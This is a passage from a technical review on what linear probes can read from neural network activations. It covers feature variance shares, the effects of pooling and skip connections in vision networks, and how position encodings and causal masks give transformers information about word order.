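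Yang and Salman proved that the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. For low degrees $k$ and long strings of $d$ bits, they fall roughly as $d^{-k}$ in both kernels. With 64 input bits, the squared weight length must be on the order of $64^3$, or about 260,000, times as large for a probe that reads the parity of four bits as for one that reads a single bit. High degrees usually account for a larger share of the total in the tangent kernel than in the other kernel.

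The size of the bias also depends on the design. In a 32-layer network with large weights and the S-shaped activation function erf, all parities of odd degree had the same eigenvalue in the activation kernel, so a probe would be able to read the parity of five bits as easily as a single bit.

These results describe untrained networks. When a network of ordinary width trains, its hidden layers change, so the formula for learning speed is only approximate. The step from spectral bias to variance shares is therefore plausible but unproven.

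There is one setting in which learning speed and variance share are linked exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. They split the correlations between inputs and targets into modes, each with a strength $s$. If all weights start out small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns a mode in a time of about

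$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon},$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $\epsilon$ is the mode's tiny initial strength in the network. The mode's variance in the hidden layer is proportional to the strength learned so far, which ends at $s$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a mode of strength 1 takes about $7\tau$ to learn and a mode of strength 0.1 about $46\tau$. The first mode also ends up with ten times the variance.

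However, $s$ measures how much of the training data a distinction explains, rather than a frequency. For example, in a toy dataset of animals and plants, the distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the one between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. A linear network also can't compute XOR, so we can't use this theory to compare a single bit with a parity.

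The function a network computes doesn't determine the variance shares either. Doubling a feature's contribution to the hidden layer and halving the weights that read it leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the feature's variance. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that a linear network with one hidden layer can compute the same function with almost any hidden representation. They also trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its classifications of the training images.

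Braun and colleagues found that the task fixes the layout of the hidden layer, up to a rotation, only if the network also minimises certain norms, such as the total squared size of the hidden activations and the weights that read them. In linear networks, the solutions that minimise this norm are the ones that best withstand random changes to the weights. Good generalisation and robustness to input noise don't fix the layout.

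Even this pressure wouldn't favour simple features in the last hidden layer. If a feature has variance $\lambda$ there, the activations contribute $\lambda$ to the norm and the readout weights contribute $1/\lambda$, apart from constants. The best $\lambda$ is the same for any two uncorrelated features that are equally common and have the same kind of output. If simple features still dominate that layer, the cause must be how the earlier layers compute them or how training proceeds.

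### One bit against a parity of four

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether simple features dominate. They trained a network with four hidden layers to compute two features of a string of random bits, each through its own output. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four other bits. The remaining bits were noise. The two features were independent and equally common, so they differed only in how hard they were to compute.

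To measure variance shares, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a regression in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the activations from the feature's value. For a yes-or-no feature, the prediction $\hat{h}$ is the average activation of the "yes" inputs or of the "no" inputs. The variance share is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2}.$$

The feature does not have to be one of the $\phi_k$. If other activity also varies along the feature's direction, an exact probe needs even larger weights than the formula $1/\lambda$ gives.

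The network learned both features perfectly, as tested on new strings. However, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what the experiments mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only around 5%. The probe for the hard feature therefore needs at least ten times the squared weight length that a probe for an easy feature with its own direction would need.

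The network learned the easy feature almost at once, which is unsurprising because a linear probe could already read it from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature. Learning the hard feature thus made the easy feature more dominant.

### Why the easy feature dominates

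The order of learning explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed. The hard feature had the larger share at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after being added. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, because the network learns it first anyway.

The other part is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, all of which involve intermediate results. For example, a hidden layer with two units could compute XOR as "OR but not AND" or as "only $x$ or only $y$".

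| $x$ | $y$ | XOR | OR | AND | only $x$ | only $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can read XOR perfectly from either pair of units, as OR minus AND in the first pair and as "only $x$" plus "only $y$" in the second. But if the four inputs are equally common, XOR accounts for only a third of the variance in each pair. The rest comes from the difference between two inputs with the same XOR, which are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in the first pair and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ in the second. If both units held copies of $x$, then $x$ would account for all of the variance.

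The two recipes are also not equivalent, because no decoder could fully reconstruct one pair of units from the other. The first pair gives the same values for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the second gives the same values for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A large network can mix many such recipes, which spreads the variance over many directions.

Different patterns of the four bits behind the hard feature can have the same parity, so Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance the exact pattern explained, rather than parity alone. When the network learned both features together, the easy feature still explained much more variance. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the patterns explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. Learning order and the variety of patterns together therefore seem to explain the bias.

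However, this comparison favors the hard feature, because the patterns also capture leftover traces of the input bits. Even in the untrained network, the patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did. The variance from these traces does not help a probe read the parity.

### Other influences on variance share

Features that are rare in the training data also explain less of the variance in a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The network learned all four, but the rare ones explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. They suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they affect more of its updates. Some of the difference would arise even if common and rare features shifted the activations by the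 same distance, because a yes-or-no feature present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$. A feature present in half of the inputs therefore contributes 2.8 times as much as one present in a tenth. This matters for safety monitoring, where the concept of interest is often rare.

Features also affect each other's shares. In networks that learned four features at once, adding easy features reduced the shares of the others, while adding hard features increased the shares of the easier ones.

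The network's design mattered less. Deeper networks had a larger gap between the easy and the hard feature, but width made little difference. The gap was slightly smaller with tanh than with a variant of ReLU, and smaller starting weights made it somewhat larger. Residual connections did not change the overall pattern in these fully connected networks, but in image networks they could change which feature had the largest share.

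The training method could reverse the bias. Without dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, every optimiser produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With moderate dropout, the gap remained under plain gradient descent, but Adam and several other common optimisers produced a slight gap in favour of the hard feature. This reversal appeared only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when the networks had reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the hard one.

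These experiments show a bias that many designs share, and fully connected designs differ mostly in how large it is. The experiments are weaker evidence that choosing another architecture would change which features are easiest to read.

### Transformers

Lampinen and colleagues then studied small transformers with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that outputs the answers one at a time. In the first task, the transformers received a string of letters and had to report whether a stretch of it matched a target exactly, whether all letters but one matched, or whether the number of matching letters was odd.

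In the decoder's last layer, simpler features explained more of the variance, as in the earlier networks. Features that came earlier in the transformer's answer also explained more than later ones. The order was random for each dataset, so this effect came from position alone. In the encoder, no feature explained much of the variance. More complex features still explained less, but features that involved more letters explained more.

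The second task used strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types. Near the output, the type of the first bracket explained much more variance than features that depended on the nesting. In the encoder, the order was nearly reversed, and the maximum nesting depth explained the most. The transformers did not learn all the features perfectly, but a feature's accuracy had no clear relation to how much variance it explained.

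In the third task, the transformers answered questions about English sentences generated from a simple grammar. Sentence structure explained the most variance in the encoder. Near the output, noun identity explained by far the most, and grammatical number (singular or plural) explained much less, even though it is the more general property. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to noun identity having more possible answers, each with its own output. Likewise, sentiment, which had three possible values, explained more variance than tense, which had two.

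Simple features therefore generally have larger shares in the last layer, but this doesn't hold across the whole network. The decoder results are also less direct evidence about competition between features, because each feature was measured at the position where the transformer reported it, not in one shared activation. Unlike language models, these transformers learned from labels to report features.

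### Weak features can still be readable

The hard feature was linearly readable, in the sense used here, even though its share of the variance was only around 5%. The network computes its output for this feature by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and that output was correct on every test string. The network's own output weights are therefore a perfect linear probe for the feature. Having a small share of the variance is different from being entangled.

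This holds only for the layer just before the output and only for features that the network learned to output. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, and the task required the parity of only one such set. With 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, the network could make at most a small fraction of the other parities linearly readable.

The variance share matters most when labels are few or the activations are noisy. Interference from other features that share the layer's limited space affects a probe in a similar way to random noise.

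This bias also matters when researchers simplify the activations before probing them. In one of the trained networks, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the principal components with the most variance. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Each additional easy feature a network learned moved the hard feature one component further down the variance ranking. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into interpretable features, may have a similar problem because their training rewards reconstructing the high-variance parts.

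A probe can also learn the wrong feature if its training data don't separate two candidates. Suppose an easy feature with a 50% share and a hard one with a 5% share always agree in the probe's training data. With the smallest weights that fit the labels, each feature contributes to the probe's score in proportion to its $\lambda_k$, so 91% of the score comes from the easy feature. The probe therefore always follows the easy feature on new inputs where the two disagree.

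Lampinen and colleagues observed this preference in practice. They trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weak predictors, but much more on the easy feature when both were strong predictors. Nonlinear classifiers behaved similarly, so a more powerful probe may not solve the problem, but training data in which the two features predict different labels would.

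Rescaling the activations to give every direction the same variance would remove the easy feature's advantage. But *Representation biases* points out that ignoring variance creates a new bias, because many directions contain only noise. At most two directions in the last hidden layer of the example network can affect its two outputs, and rescaling would amplify all the others too. Rescaling each neuron separately would probably help less, because most neurons that responded to the hard feature responded more strongly to the easy one.

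A feature with a small share can still be important to the network. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the line between the average "yes" and the average "no" activation for each feature. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test string without changing the other answer, except when the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift than the easy one, as expected if the network reads it with larger weights.

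*Representation biases* warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals and overlook the rest. Experiments that alter the activations don't fully solve this, because researchers usually use methods that favour strong signals to choose what to alter. Probes have an advantage because their labels specify which feature to look for, but someone must first think of the feature and collect the labels.

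### Computing with encrypted features

All the features in these experiments left some linear trace in the activations. *Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute with features that leave none. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting them. Each step takes encrypted values and produces a new one, which decrypts to the result the same step would have given on the original data. Every feature in the calculation affects the result, but the encryption is designed so that nobody can read the features without the key, and a linear probe would not find them.

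The example proves that useful computation doesn't require linearly readable features, but it doesn't suggest that trained networks work this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and *Representation biases* suggests that practical constraints like this may push learning systems towards simpler formats. A network whose final layer is linear also has to make its outputs linearly readable in the last hidden layer, though features it uses only in intermediate steps don't have to be.

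## How do pooling and skip connections change which visual features can be read?

Pooling makes fine patterns in an image harder for a network to learn, and it can erase information that no probe on a later layer could recover. Skip (residual) connections may shift a network's activations from colour towards shape, but the evidence is a comparison of two networks, and the result reversed when the images changed. A network's training task seems to affect what a probe can read more than either pooling or skip connections do.

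### Simple patterns that large networks miss

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. Pooling layers shrink these maps, for example by averaging neighbouring values.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, tested convolutional networks on some of the simplest concepts an image can contain. In each of their datasets, an image of 32 by 32 grey pixels has the form

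$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + w.$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $v$ is a wave pattern with a fixed spacing and orientation, scaled to length 1. The noise $w$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction except along $v$, where it is zero. The weighted sum $v \cdot x$ therefore equals $\epsilon y$ exactly, so a linear probe on the raw pixels can classify every image correctly. Logistic regression did so on new images at every noise level tested.

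The well-known image networks VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did much worse. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\sigma = 3$ and 10,000 training images, they classified nearly all the training images correctly, but for many patterns they failed on new images because they had memorised the noise instead of finding the pattern. DenseNet-121 succeeded with only a few patterns.

The correct label in every dataset is the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels, and only the direction of the weights differs, so spectral bias, as described earlier, can't explain the differences in accuracy. A learner that treated all directions alike would find every dataset equally hard. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, accuracy became about equal across the patterns. Removing pooling gives a network more capacity to memorise, so excess capacity wasn't the cause of the failures.

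### How pooling favours coarse patterns

Suppose a pooling layer averages each pair of neighbouring pixels in a row and keeps one value per pair. A pattern that switches between light and dark at every pixel averages to zero and is lost. Coarser patterns survive, but they pick up extra noise through aliasing. With half as many values, two different frequencies in the original row produce the same pattern in the output, so noise at one frequency obscures the signal at the other.

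Let $g$ be the factor by which averaging shrinks the labelled pattern, and $h$ the factor for the pattern that aliases onto it. For this kind of pooling, the formula that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derived for the best accuracy any classifier can reach afterwards becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{g}{h}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a pattern that repeats every $T$ pixels, $g = \cos(\pi/T)$ and $h = \sin(\pi/T)$. With $T = 8$, $g$ is 0.92 and $h$ is 0.38. If $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, the best accuracy is $\Phi(0.80)$, or 79%. Before pooling it was 100%.

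This limit applies when pooling acts directly on the image. A network can avoid most of the loss if an earlier convolutional layer filters out the competing frequency, but training still has to find that filter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues studied this with a simplified linear network, in which the convolutional layers multiply each frequency $t$ by an adjustable number and pooling multiplies it by a fixed number $m_t$. The speed of training for a label at frequency $\ell$ depends on

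$$\zeta(\ell) = \frac{\epsilon^2 m_\ell^2}{\sigma^2 \max_t m_t^2}.$$

The numerator measures how much the loss curves because of the signal, and the denominator measures how much it curves because of the noise. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most. If $\zeta$ is large, that is the signal direction, and training is fast. If $\zeta$ is around 1 or less, the noise makes training oscillate, and progress on the signal is slow.

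The table gives both quantities for the pooling layer in the example. The accuracies assume $\sigma = 3$, and the values of $\zeta$ assume $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise level Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used when they timed the training of real networks. Even with so little noise, the networks took much longer to learn some patterns than others.

| Pattern repeats every | Best accuracy after pooling | $\zeta$ |
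|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 99.96% | 4.0 |
| 8 pixels | 79% | 3.4 |
| 4 pixels | 63% | 2.0 |
| 3 pixels | 58% | 1.0 |
| 2 pixels | 50% | 0 |

Information that pooling has destroyed is absent from all later layers, so a probe can't read it there. Slow training only makes the network less likely to build a useful filter. The experiments measure learnability, meaning whether a network trained on a concept gets it right on new images. They don't show what a probe could read from a network trained on something else.

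### Directions that an architecture favours

Wave patterns were a convenient choice, but they don't capture the whole bias. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defined an architecture's neural anisotropy directions as a set of perpendicular directions in the input space, ranked by how readily the architecture separates data along them. They estimated the ranking without any training. For many random settings of the weights $\theta$, they computed how the output $f_\theta(x)$ responds to small changes in the pixels, and then took the eigenvectors of

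$$G = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\, \nabla_x f_\theta(x)^\top\right].$$

A direction has a large eigenvalue if moving the input along it typically changes an untrained network's output a lot. In the simplified pooling network, the eigenvalues are proportional to $m_t^2$, so frequencies that the pooling layer preserves better have larger eigenvalues.

In real networks, accuracy fell steadily down the ranking of directions, whereas it had not fallen steadily with frequency. ResNet-18's top-ranked directions each mix many frequencies. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 had the strongest bias, although they are the best of these networks at recognising photographs.

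Two tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, suggest that the directions matter for real images too. In one, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced a little of each training image's content with a faint signal that identified its class. ResNet-18 learned little else when the signal lay along the top directions, and it classified unaltered test images very poorly, but when the signal lay along the bottom directions, it learned the ordinary features and did almost as well as usual.

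In the other test, they reversed the ranking inside each image, moving content along the first direction to the last and vice versa. This loses no information, and a linear probe on the raw pixels could read the same concepts from both versions. The networks still reached about 0% training error on the reversed images but were substantially less accurate on new ones.

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extended this work to concepts that need a curved boundary. In one task, the two classes formed concentric circles in a plane, and every other direction of the input contained only noise. Fully connected networks learned the task however the plane was oriented, but ResNet-18 rarely learned it when the orientation was random.

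They explain this by hypothesizing that training mainly changes a network's sensitivity in input directions to which it was already sensitive. For a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image, they proved that $G$ initially changes in proportion to $GSG$ as the layer gets wide, where $S$ describes how the training data vary. If the data vary equally in all directions, the network's sensitivity along a direction whose eigenvalue in $G$ is 1/100 of the largest initially changes only 1/10,000 as much as its sensitivity along the top direction. The hypothesis is a conjecture for other architectures, but their experiments on LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer support it.

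Movahedi and colleagues also trained networks on data that could be classified using either of two features, one that a flat boundary could separate and one that needed a curved boundary. When both features lay along favoured directions, the image networks relied entirely on the flat one. As the flat one moved to less favoured directions, the networks increasingly relied on the curved one. The usual bias towards simple features therefore depends on which input directions those features lie along. All of these results, like those of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, are about learnability.

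### What probes read before and after training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of single objects whose colour, shape and texture varied independently, with seven possible values for each. They then measured how accurately linear probes could read these features from the upper layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network without skip connections, and ResNet-50, a much deeper network with skip connections.

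Probes could read colour, shape and texture better than chance from both AlexNet and ResNet-50, even when the networks had random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. Probes read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, but accuracy for all three features fell in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers.

The two designs differed more on images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. With 23 possible letters, guessing would be right 4.3% of the time. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time. Probes on an untrained ResNet-50 did so about 25% of the time, and slightly less often after the final pooling layer.

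Next, Hermann and Lampinen trained each network to classify one of the features. Probes for that feature improved unless they were already perfect. Probes for the other features did worse than on the untrained network but still better than chance, so training had partly removed the information about them.

They also made datasets in which two features predicted the label equally well. When the features were colour and shape, probes of the trained networks read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When they were shape and texture, probes read shape better. In AlexNet, training could make the less readable feature harder to read than it had been before, although it predicted every label. In both pairs, the feature that probes read better after training was the one they had read better before it.

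This prediction is based on three features and two pairings. The order was the same in both architectures, so it may come from the images as much as from the networks. For example, a single pixel of the object is enough to identify its colour, but not its shape. When Hermann and Lampinen compared whole representations, the training task strongly influenced how similar two networks were, while the architecture had only a small effect.

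A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the labels better. In an experiment on bit strings, Hermann and Lampinen trained fully connected networks on labels that a hard, XOR-type feature predicted 90% of the time. Once an easy feature predicted the labels 80% of the time, the networks relied on the easy one. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so the unused hard feature was mostly absent rather than encoded nonlinearly.

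### Colour in plain networks, shape in ResNets

Probe accuracy is a poor measure of how prominent a feature is in the activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares trained and untrained fully connected networks of the same width in a simulation. Probe accuracy alone did not distinguish them, but the probed quantities accounted for almost all the variance in the trained networks' main directions and only about 20% in the untrained networks'.

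Image architectures differ most clearly in how much of the variance in their representations each visual feature explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and a ResNet-18 to report an object's colour, shape and texture, with ten options for each. At the final pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in the plain network, while shape explained the most in the ResNet. The difference was weaker in the next layer, just before the output.

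Both networks learned colour first and shape last, so ease of learning does not explain the ResNet's result. Colour briefly had the largest share in the ResNet too, but shape soon overtook it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that skip connections may favour features that require combining information from a large area, as shape does. Their transformers' encoders, which also have skip connections, gave relatively large shares to features that involved more of the input.

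Their follow-up experiments make the contrast look less general:

| Task | Feature with the larger share in the ResNet |
|---|---|
| One object, ten options per feature | Shape |
| One object, two options per feature | Shape, but by less |
| Two options per feature, with two other objects to ignore | Colour and texture |

In another task, the networks classified one object and detected whether two others matched in colour, shape or texture. In both architectures, colour and texture had larger shares than shape, but the differences almost disappeared just before the output. Features of a single object had larger shares than matches between objects, which are harder to compute. This bias towards simpler features was more consistent across the experiments than the bias between colour and shape.

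The comparison also can't isolate the effect of skip connections, because ResNet-18 is deeper than the plain network and pools in different places. Adding skip connections to fully connected networks did not change which feature dominated, and *Training the Untrainable* (2024) reports that skip connections in untrained networks had little influence on the representation. A cleaner test would add skip connections to the plain network and change nothing else.

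Both networks had learned to report all three features, so the contrast does not mean that a probe on the layer before the output would fail on colour in the ResNet or on shape in the plain network.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers split an image into patches and use attention to combine information between them. They usually have skip connections but don't need pooling between layers. If these design choices determined which features are readable, probes should give different results on vision transformers and convolutional networks.

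*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how 12 networks represent the total number of black and white dots in an image and the proportion that are white. The networks included AlexNet, ResNet-50, several vision transformers and a state-space model.

A linear classifier could compare the number of dots in two images almost as well using AlexNet's activations before training as after. It picked the image with more dots 84.5% of the time before training and 85.4% after the network was trained on photographs. But before training, it could not tell which image had the higher proportion of white dots when that image contained fewer white dots. It was right 49.9% of the time, which is chance, compared with 60.6% after training. An untrained network can therefore make one quantity linearly readable but not a related one.

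Training on photographs had a similar effect in all 12 networks, although their designs were very different. It increased the angle between the directions that encode number and those that encode proportion, and reduced the overlap between the activations for different combinations of number and proportion. The size of these changes may still depend on the design. To find out which change helps a probe, Cho and colleagues altered the activations of trained networks. Increasing the overlap made linear decoders less accurate, while changing the angle had little effect.

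*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examines 79 architectures with random weights and finds that they share far more structure than expected by chance. This structure differs strongly from what trained networks share, so the features that are prominent before training may be a poor guide to those that are prominent afterwards.

The best recent evidence for a difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers concerns texture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared the convolutional network VGG-19 with three vision transformers by checking whether images that are close together in one network's activations are also close together in another's. For simple artificial textures, this was true among the three transformers but not between them and VGG-19. The gap was smaller for photographs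 of textures and smallest for photographs of objects.

The three transformers gave similar results despite their different training objectives, which suggests that architecture plays a part. But VGG-19 was the only convolutional network, and its training also differed from theirs. The measure also compares which images are neighbours, and a probe can read the same concept from two networks that arrange images differently.

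Probes show that vision transformers encode more than texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains linear probes to separate an object from its background, then tests them on images with randomly replaced textures. The probes still worked well for most of the models, so they must have relied on shape. Early convolutional networks, by contrast, tended to classify objects by texture. This isn't a controlled comparison, because those results measure the networks' classifications rather than what a probe could read.

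### Padding reveals position

Probes can read absolute position from many layers of convolutional networks, even though a filter that does the same thing everywhere shouldn't reveal where in the image a feature is. The main reason is the edges of the image. Where a filter reaches past the edge, most networks fill in the missing values with zeros, which is called zero padding.

Zero padding can make activations depend on the distance to the edge, even when the image is uniform. For example, if every pixel in a row equals 1 and a filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours, the output is 2 at the edge and 3 everywhere else. Applying the filter again gives 5 at the edge, then 8, then 9 from there inwards. Each further layer extends this effect one pixel further inwards. If the row wrapped around instead, every output would be 3 after the first application and 9 after the second.

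*Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) finds that training networks with zero padding adds more position information than reflecting, repeating or wrapping the image. In *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier metrics of position information were unreliable. Using their own metrics, they found that the position pattern arises mainly during training and depends less on the type of padding. The two findings are partly compatible, because padding can make position available while training determines how strongly the network represents it.

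A linear probe can recover position after global average pooling by comparing channels, even though pooling averages each channel over the whole image. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that position survives because different channels encode different locations. For example, if one channel responds only to objects near the left edge, its average still shows whether an object is there.

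Vision transformers usually receive the position of each image patch as part of their input. *What DINO saw* (2026) uses linear probes to measure how much of this position information remains in the features of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. The tests include textures and pure noise, where a patch's content doesn't reveal its location. Switching to another position encoding, ALiBi, reduced the positional bias in the features.

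## How do attention and position encodings shape what can be read about order?

Attention alone does not account for word order, so a transformer must get order from a position encoding or from a mask that hides later words. The choice affects what a probe can read, because some encodings put position directly into the residual stream, while rotary encodings, used in many current language models, act only on the attention weights. Language models tend to store position as a slowly varying curve, which makes rough position easier to read than exact position.

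### Why attention ignores order

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at every layer. Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's activation by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Apart from a constant that scales the dot products, its output for token $i$ is

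$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the position of token $j$. Swapping "dog" and "man" in "dog bites man" only reorders the terms of the sum, so "bites" gets the same activation in both sentences. The other layers process each token separately and can't restore the difference, so the activations contain no information about word order.

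### Where position comes from

The original transformer used sinusoidal encodings. For position $t$ and activations of $d$ numbers, the encoding is a vector $p_t$ with entries

$$p_t[2k] = \sin\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2k/d}}\right), \qquad p_t[2k+1] = \cos\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2k/d}}\right).$$

The original Transformer encodes position with sine and cosine waves whose cycles range from about 6 tokens to tens of thousands. GPT-2 and BERT instead learn one vector for each position. Both kinds of model add the position vector to the token's embedding before the first layer, so position is in the residual stream from the start.

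Rotary encodings (RoPE) split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $k$ turns by $g_k = 10000^{-2k/d}$ radians per token, where $d$ is now the length of the query and $k$ starts at 0. If $R$ is the matrix that rotates every pair by one step, the score for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$(R^i q_i) \cdot (R^j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R^{\,j-i} k_j),$$

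so the rotations contribute only the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi, another relative encoding, subtracts a penalty from each score that grows with distance.

Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask provides information about order even without a position encoding. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and every text begins with the same marker. At position $m$, the marker's value makes up $1/m$ of the head's output, and a linear probe can read that fraction. Neighboring positions quickly become harder to tell apart, though, because the fraction halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501.

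### Slow waves and fast waves

A single wave of frequency $\omega$ gives a linear probe two numbers at position $t$, $\cos \omega t$ and $\sin \omega t$. Any weighted sum of them plus an offset has the form $A\cos(\omega(t - t_0)) + c$. Training the probe can therefore change the wave's height, shift and offset, but not its frequency.

In a text of 64 tokens, the cosine of a wave with a 128-token period falls steadily from the first token to the last, so one threshold separates the first half of the text from the second. A probe can also place the wave's peak at a single position $t_0$, but the neighbouring positions then score 0.9988, against 1 at the peak, so the probe can pick out $t_0$ only if the noise along the sine and cosine directions is tiny. The probe can't read whether a position is odd or even, because the answer changes at every token and the wave crosses any threshold at most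 twice.

| Tokens per cycle | Which half of the text? | Gap between the peak and its neighbours | Odd or even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Yes | 0.0012 | No |
| 8 | No | 0.29, but the peak recurs every 8 tokens | No |
| 2 | No | 2, but the peak recurs every 2 tokens | Yes |

Reading exact position requires fast waves to separate neighbouring tokens and slow waves to tell the fast waves' repeated peaks apart. A linear probe can combine them by using $p_{t_0}$, the encoding of the target position $t_0$, as its weights. Its score at position $t$ is then $\sum_k \cos(\omega_k(t - t_0))$, which reaches its maximum only at $t_0$. Telling odd positions from even ones is still hard, because it requires a wave that advances $\pi$ radians per token, and the fastest standard wave advances only 1. A probe can combine many waves into a signal that alternates at every token over a short stretch, but only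 with very large weights whose contributions nearly cancel.

*Directional Contextual Representations for Dependency Relations* (Arthanari, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well linear and nonlinear probes read word position, as part of a study of dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words. The probes sorted each word's position into ten buckets, using activations from a recurrent network rather than a transformer, with a sinusoidal position encoding appended. A linear probe was right 51.4% of the time and a probe with one hidden layer 66.8%, a gap of 15.4 points. Without the encoding, they scored 40.7% and 48.3%, so the encoding helped both probes but helped the nonlinear one more.

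Arthanari and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoding, since turning waves into buckets is nonlinear. The task may also contribute. The encoding fixes a word's position exactly, so a nonlinear probe should have come close to 100% if the buckets depended only on position. The buckets were probably tenths of the sentence, in which case the probe also had to combine position with sentence length.

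### Position without an encoding

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter language models with learned, sinusoidal and ALiBi position encodings, and one with no encoding. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make prediction as hard, was 13.10 without an encoding, 13.05 with learned encodings, and 12.51 with ALiBi, which did best.

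They then trained a classifier on each layer to predict a token's position out of 1,024. In the model without an encoding, the classifier was at chance at the start of the network, but by the fourth layer it could predict where tokens were. By the middle of the network, its average error was about the same as in the model with learned encodings. All the models lost much of this information in their last layers. The model without an encoding also depended on word order. Shuffling the tokens before the one it had to predict raised its loss from about 4 to about 11.

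The causal mask seems to let models learn word order without a position encoding. Haviv and colleagues also trained masked language models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides and have no causal mask. Without a position encoding, these models had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 with each of the three encodings.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows that a causal transformer carries information about position even before training. Chi, Fan and colleagues fed random vectors to a transformer with random weights and no position encoding, and a classifier on its activations could still estimate each token's position. The estimates improved as they added layers. Attention weights in such a network are almost even, so the output at position $m$ is close to an average of $m$ random vectors, and its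 variance falls as $1/m$.

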